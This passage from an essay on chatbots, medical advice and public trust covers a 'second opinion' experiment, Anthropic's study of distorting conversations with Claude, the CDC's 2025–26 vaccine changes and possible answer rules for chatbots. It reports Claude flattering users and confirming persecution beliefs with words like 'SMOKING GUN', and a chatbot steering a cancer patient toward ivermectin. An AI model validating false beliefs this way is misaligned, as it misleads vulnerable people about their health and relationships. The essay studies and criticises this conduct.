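An experiment can test the effect of disagreement more directly, because the researchers control what the AI says. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a doctor played by a language model. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought, and offered to get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot either agreed or disagreed.

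When CareBot disagreed with Dr. Alex, participants saw the medical advice as more uncertain, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in the doctor. When CareBot agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor was lazier. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), an article from Penn State, where one of the four researchers works, links the impression of laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's own summary is the better guide. The link with agreement also makes sense, since a doctor who asks a machine and gets the same answer may seem to have wasted the patient's time.

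These effects appeared mainly among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Tutella adds that disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who think machines are more accurate and objective than humans. Someone who distrusts doctors and believes computers are neutral might therefore lose trust especially easily, although the experiment did not select for such people.

The experiment can show that an AI's disagreement affects how people see a doctor they have just met. It is less informative about a patient who asks a chatbot at home, because the doctor in the experiment suggested the second opinion, which may itself affect trust. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, a randomised survey experiment, found that people trusted a doctor less when the researchers merely mentioned that the doctor used AI. A brief session about stress also involves much less risk than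 a decision about leukaemia, and Dr. Alex had no history with the participants and no hospital affiliation.

Real patients sometimes trust their doctors over the AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, found that patients checked chatbots' answers against their doctors' explanations and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted. Joe Riley, by contrast, sent his oncologist a Perplexity report to justify waiting. Patients may side with whichever source they trusted more to begin with. If so, disagreement would do the most damage among people who already distrust doctors, but neither study tested this.

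### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Surveys and interviews rely on what people remember and choose to tell. Anthropic can examine actual conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of them from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values.

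To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A more capable version then rated the rest on several scales, including one for how far Claude's replies could distort the user's view of reality:

| Rating | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
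| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives made-up information |

Severe cases made up 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic. At least 7,200 conversations, or about 1 in 200, were moderate or severe. The combined figure matters more for institutional distrust because a reply that readily agrees that a hospital is hiding something would more likely count as moderate, while one that confirms a government plot against the user would count as severe.

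In these 7,200 conversations, Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely by making things up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users asked for more validation, and their theories grew. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users became certain in much the same way, so this process seems to occur among real people too.

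The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some users had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation and expressed no regret.

Health was one of the riskier subjects. About 5% of conversations about health care and wellness had a moderate or severe rating, compared with less than 1% of those about software. But the 5% also includes conversations in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. A patient who let Claude choose between two treatments could count even if everything Claude said was true. The study does not report the share of health conversations in which Claude validated a false medical belief.

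Users seemed to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, those classed as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company trains a model on such feedback.

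Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this collection between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in Claude may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What conversation logs cannot show

The rates are per conversation, not per person. Suppose that someone has 200 conversations with Claude in a year and that each has the same 0.076% chance of being severe. The chance of at least one severe conversation would be:

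1 − (1 − 0.00076)²⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The true share of users is probably much lower, because a few people are likely to account for many of the severe conversations. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so someone like Winters, whose trouble built up over months, might appear in their data as a long series of fairly mild exchanges.

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure would count a moderate case rated severe as a success. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 750 of the 1,140. The count probably also misses some severe cases, since the first filter screened out about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

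Anthropic acknowledges that the tool is sensitive to how researchers word their questions, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The company also has an interest in how its product looks, although it reported several unflattering results and published its rating instructions. In 2026 it let three outside groups run their own studies on newer conversations, but none studied distrust.

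Even a perfect rating would not show whether Claude caused any harm. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have believed the theory for years, and someone who ends a relationship may have been about to do so anyway. The logs don't show what users believed beforehand, and there is no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Sharma and colleagues think their count of adopted beliefs is probably too low, because people often act after the chat ends and never mention it. That is plausible for actions, but the count may also include beliefs that Claude did not cause.

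A model that reads only the conversation also can't reliably determine whether an accusation is true. If a patient writes that a clinic ignored her symptoms for two years, the evidence is in her medical records. If Claude agrees with her, it might be distorting her view of reality or correctly describing what happened, and the rating depends on which seems more likely from her account.

Sharma and colleagues also looked only for harm, although the logs could in principle show how often Claude eases distrust as well as how often it feeds it. If Claude persuaded a frightened patient to keep an appointment, or explained a doctor's reasoning as AI did for some of Ding and Wang's interviewees, the conversation would have received a rating of "none".

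## When distrust is justified and official advice is disputed

In most experiments so far, success meant that a chatbot made people less suspicious. That is sensible for the moon landings, where the official account is true. But in late 2025 and 2026 American health officials gave people good reasons to doubt them, and a chatbot that always defended the official position on vaccines would sometimes have defended a false claim.

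### What the CDC changed

The CDC's page on vaccines and autism used to say that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and Autism spectrum disorder". In November 2025 it was changed to say that "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim." CDC officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* said political appointees had made the change without asking the relevant staff. KFF Health News reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and for years a leader of the anti-vaccine movement, told the New York Times he had ordered the change himself. The phrase "vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page, with a footnote attributing this to an agreement with Senator Cassidy (Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*).

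Kennedy's department argued that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, but decades of research have found no link. The page was still up in July 2026, when a senator asked the nominee for CDC director whether she would remove it, according to ABC News' *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026).

In January 2026 the CDC also went from recommending that every child be vaccinated against 17 diseases to recommending it for 11. It limited its recommendations for the flu, COVID-19, rotavirus, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and respiratory syncytial virus vaccines to high-risk children or left the decision to parents and their doctors. It still recommended the HPV vaccine for every child, but with one dose instead of two or three, as KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* notes.

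Medical societies responded with their own schedules, and some states adopted them (Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) added a note that it did not currently endorse the CDC's version.

Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, but the schedule of vaccines recommended for every child also depends on how much illness a country will accept and how much it wants to leave to parents. The government pointed out that the United States recommended more vaccines than countries such as Denmark, and a reasonable person could prefer a shorter list without believing anything false. The better objection was that the CDC had not consulted its advisory committee on vaccines, and a federal judge blocked the new schedule for that reason in March.

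On 10 August President Trump signed an order calling for similar cuts and for splitting the MMR vaccine into three injections. An executive order cannot change the schedule by itself (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*), so the July 2025 version remained in force. By late September the CDC had stopped making decisions on vaccines, according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026).

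### Trust fell further than confidence in vaccines

Kennedy had predicted that the January changes would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF polled 1,426 adults later that month. Among the half who had heard at least something about the changes, 53% said they now trusted federal health agencies less and 14% said more. People are poor judges of how their own views have changed, but repeated polls also show a decline. The table includes an Axios/Ipsos poll, described in CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, and a poll by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard.

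| Poll | Trust in | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | The CDC, for reliable vaccine information | Democrats | 64% (September 2025) | 55% (January 2026) |
| Axios/Ipsos | Federal advice on childhood vaccines | All adults | 71% (June 2025) | 60% (March 2026) |
| de Beaumont Foundation | CDC health recommendations | All adults | About 75% (2025) | 50% (2026) |
| de Beaumont Foundation | CDC health recommendations | Democrats | 92% (2025) | 34% (2026) |

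One poll found that 55% of Democrats trusted the CDC and another found 34%, possibly because the polls asked different questions. Trust fell most steeply among Democrats, and some of them may have been reacting to who was in charge rather than to anything the agency had done. If so, their distrust happened to be warranted, but they had not based it on the evidence.

Confidence in the older vaccines held up much better. In KFF's January poll, 81% of adults were confident that the MMR vaccine was safe for children, while only 47% trusted the CDC for vaccine information. Even if everyone who trusted the CDC was also confident in the vaccine, a large group must have been confident without trusting the agency:

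81 − 47 = 34% of adults, at least

People can therefore believe something true about a vaccine without trusting the agency that is supposed to tell them about it.

### How chatbots have answered

No published test seems to have compared chatbots' answers to the same vaccine questions before and after the CDC changed its position. Tiller and colleagues' audit came nine months before the change, when the CDC and the medical societies still largely agreed. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worse on open-ended questions, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). They answered confidently throughout, with few caveats. A confident tone does little harm when the authorities agree, but in 2026 it could have kept parents from learning that there was a dispute.

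Such answers would now be hard to grade, as an informal check at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia shows. Before the January changes, staff there asked an AI tool which vaccines a 6-year-old needed. It called the flu vaccine optional, which they counted as an error. A few weeks or months later, the same answer would have matched the CDC's new schedule and contradicted the AAP's, and after the judge's ruling in March it would have contradicted both.

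A chatbot that relies on its training may therefore give outdated advice, and one that searches the web may find the autism page. The virologist Angela Rasmussen told KFF Health News that the page "will be cited as evidence, even though it's completely invented". She was talking about efforts to drop most childhood vaccines, but a chatbot searching for an official source could also cite the page.

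### A patient ChatGPT sent to hospital

Doubting a doctor can also be justified, and a chatbot can help a patient who has been told too little or nothing. Bethany Crystal woke with red spots all over her legs. She described them to ChatGPT and says it replied, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk." She went to an emergency room and after three days was diagnosed with immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. Crystal thinks she might not have gone in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent (WYSU's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026)).

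The article gives little detail about what her doctors did, though their part was essential. ChatGPT recognised that the spots might mean bleeding, but she needed a blood test to find out whether her platelets were low and a hospital to treat her. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT kept him in a recliner for five weeks, so the effect of the chatbot's advice depends greatly on whether it leads to an examination.

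Nothing in Crystal's story suggests that she distrusted doctors. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, describes people who had more reason to. Medical students learn that the common explanation is usually right, but several patients have told deBronkart that they turned out to have a rare illness, so they were right to doubt the first answer they got. He also often hears of AI spotting the symptom that set a rare illness apart.

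But people whose chatbot sent them after a zebra that wasn't there have less reason to tell the story. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients with some symptom have a rare disease. A chatbot correctly suspects it in 9 of them and wrongly suspects it in 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people. The share of its suspicions that are correct is:

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

These numbers are invented, but any rare disease produces the same problem. An 8% chance of something dangerous is a good reason to ask for a blood test, but not to turn down treatment for the common illness. Joe Riley treated this kind of suspicion as a diagnosis. The physician Robert Wachter, whom WYSU also interviewed, is optimistic about AI in medicine, but he describes a patient with treatable testicular cancer whom AI advised to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites.

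### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the idea that society needs more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", she argues. We should trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, which means judging how trustworthy someone is in a particular respect.

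She adds that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they have placed it well, while misplaced trust is valuable to those who want to dupe them (Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*). A health agency that judges its success by its trust ratings, or a researcher who scores a chatbot by how much it raises those ratings, is therefore measuring the wrong thing.

Among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement who had heard about the new schedule, 28% told KFF that it made them trust federal agencies more, and 27% less. Someone in the first group may simply want parents to have more choice. But a father who distrusted the CDC because he thought it was hiding a link between vaccines and autism might begin to trust it when it changes its page. A survey would record this as an improvement, but by O'Neill's standard his trust is worse placed than his distrust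 was, because the agency has become less reliable on the question he cares about.

The opposite mistake is to distrust everything the CDC says. One autism researcher told The Transmitter that most of the agency's information about autism, apart from its statements on vaccines, remained accurate and helpful. A mother who wants to know the early signs of autism can still sensibly use that information.

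O'Neill's standard is hard for most parents to meet because they can't evaluate vaccine studies. She accepts that trust never comes with guarantees and that people will sometimes misplace it. But parents don't need to understand epidemiology to see why it matters that a health secretary ordered a scientific page rewritten without asking the agency's specialists. A chatbot could tell them how the page was changed, which would help them more than urging them to trust or distrust the CDC.

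Crystal's trust in ChatGPT was well placed partly because she relied on it for so little. If it had been wrong, she would have wasted an evening in an emergency room, and doctors would have found the mistake. Riley relied on Perplexity for a conclusion his doctors had already rejected, and he risked losing his chance of treatment if it was wrong. A chatbot needs to be more reliable for a use like Riley's than for one like Crystal's.

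### Four possible rules for a chatbot

A developer has to decide what its chatbot does when the authorities disagree. The chatbot could defer to official bodies, defer to expert consensus, weigh the evidence itself, or present the dispute and let the user judge. In February 2026, after the new schedule and before the judge blocked it, a chatbot following each of these rules would have answered roughly as follows.

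| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should every child have a flu vaccine? |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to official bodies | Nobody has ruled it out | No, decide with a doctor |
| Defer to expert consensus | No | Yes |
| Weigh the evidence | No, if the model weighs it well | Depends partly on the value it gives to parents' choice |
| Present the dispute | The CDC and paediatricians disagree | The CDC and paediatricians disagree |

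When chatbots defer to official bodies, private companies don't decide what counts as sound medical advice. Courts and voters can hold an agency to account, as the March ruling showed, and parents need to know the official schedule because it affects insurance and school requirements. But a single order from Kennedy would have changed what every chatbot that defers to official bodies told people about autism. It is also unclear which official body a chatbot should follow when states and the federal government recommend different things.

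Following expert consensus would have kept the answer about autism correct. Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026) describes how paediatricians, obstetricians and infectious disease specialists all publicly opposed the administration, and a politician cannot easily take over that many organisations. But somebody must still decide who the experts are. The CDC's advisory committee was the obvious choice until Kennedy picked its members himself. Consensus can also fail patients, as it did the women whose doctors saw nothing physically wrong with them. A user who thinks doctors protect one another is also unlikely to be persuaded by their agreement.

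A model that weighs the evidence itself could avoid repeating the errors of both a captured agency and a mistaken profession. On vaccines it has a huge literature to draw on, and GPT-4 Turbo got very few medical facts wrong in the larger American HPV trial. But Riley's report also looked like a careful weighing of evidence, and he could not tell that it wasn't. Sycophancy may bias a model towards what the user already believes. The developer may also bias it, as xAI could have done by telling Grok not to defer to mainstream authority. A committee at least publishes its conclusions where critics can find the errors, whereas a chatbot may make different mistakes across many private conversations.

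Presenting the dispute seems closest to O'Neill's view, because it leaves the user to decide whom to trust. It works well for the flu vaccine, but for the autism claim it creates false balance, since only one side has the evidence. That could do harm, because most people are unsure about the claim rather than convinced of it (KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025)), and hearing that the authorities disagree gives them good reason to stay unsure. Presenting a dispute would also have been a poor way to answer Crystal, who needed to be told to go to hospital.

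I doubt any one of these rules could cover all the cases, but the differences between the cases suggest how to combine the rules. If asked about autism, a chatbot could report what the CDC's page now claims, explain who changed it and how, and state plainly that decades of studies have found no link. If asked about the flu vaccine, it could give both recommendations and the reasons for them. In a possible emergency, it should send the user to someone who can examine her. The model must still judge which disputes are real, so this approach keeps some of the risk of letting a model weigh the evidence, but the user can at least see whom the model disagrees with.

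### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Its central idea is a "Chain of Command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users (OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*). It does not rank sources of fact, such as the CDC. On factual matters, the 2025 version listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the rule "Assume an objective point of view", a user-level default that users can change. Another rule is "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A parent who asks for only the case for a shorter vaccine schedule can presumably get it.

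Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to be even-handed where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. This would favour following the evidence over the CDC's page on autism, and presenting both sides on the schedule. The difficult step is deciding which kind of question a user has asked, and a user who distrusts the CDC may disagree with Claude about that.

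A developer's written rules don't guarantee how its chatbot will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers may not always follow its constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. For vaccines, outsiders could run a simple test of their own by asking each chatbot the same questions before and after the CDC next changes its advice. If a chatbot's answers about autism changed when only the agency's wording had changed, it would be deferring to officials, whatever its developer had written.
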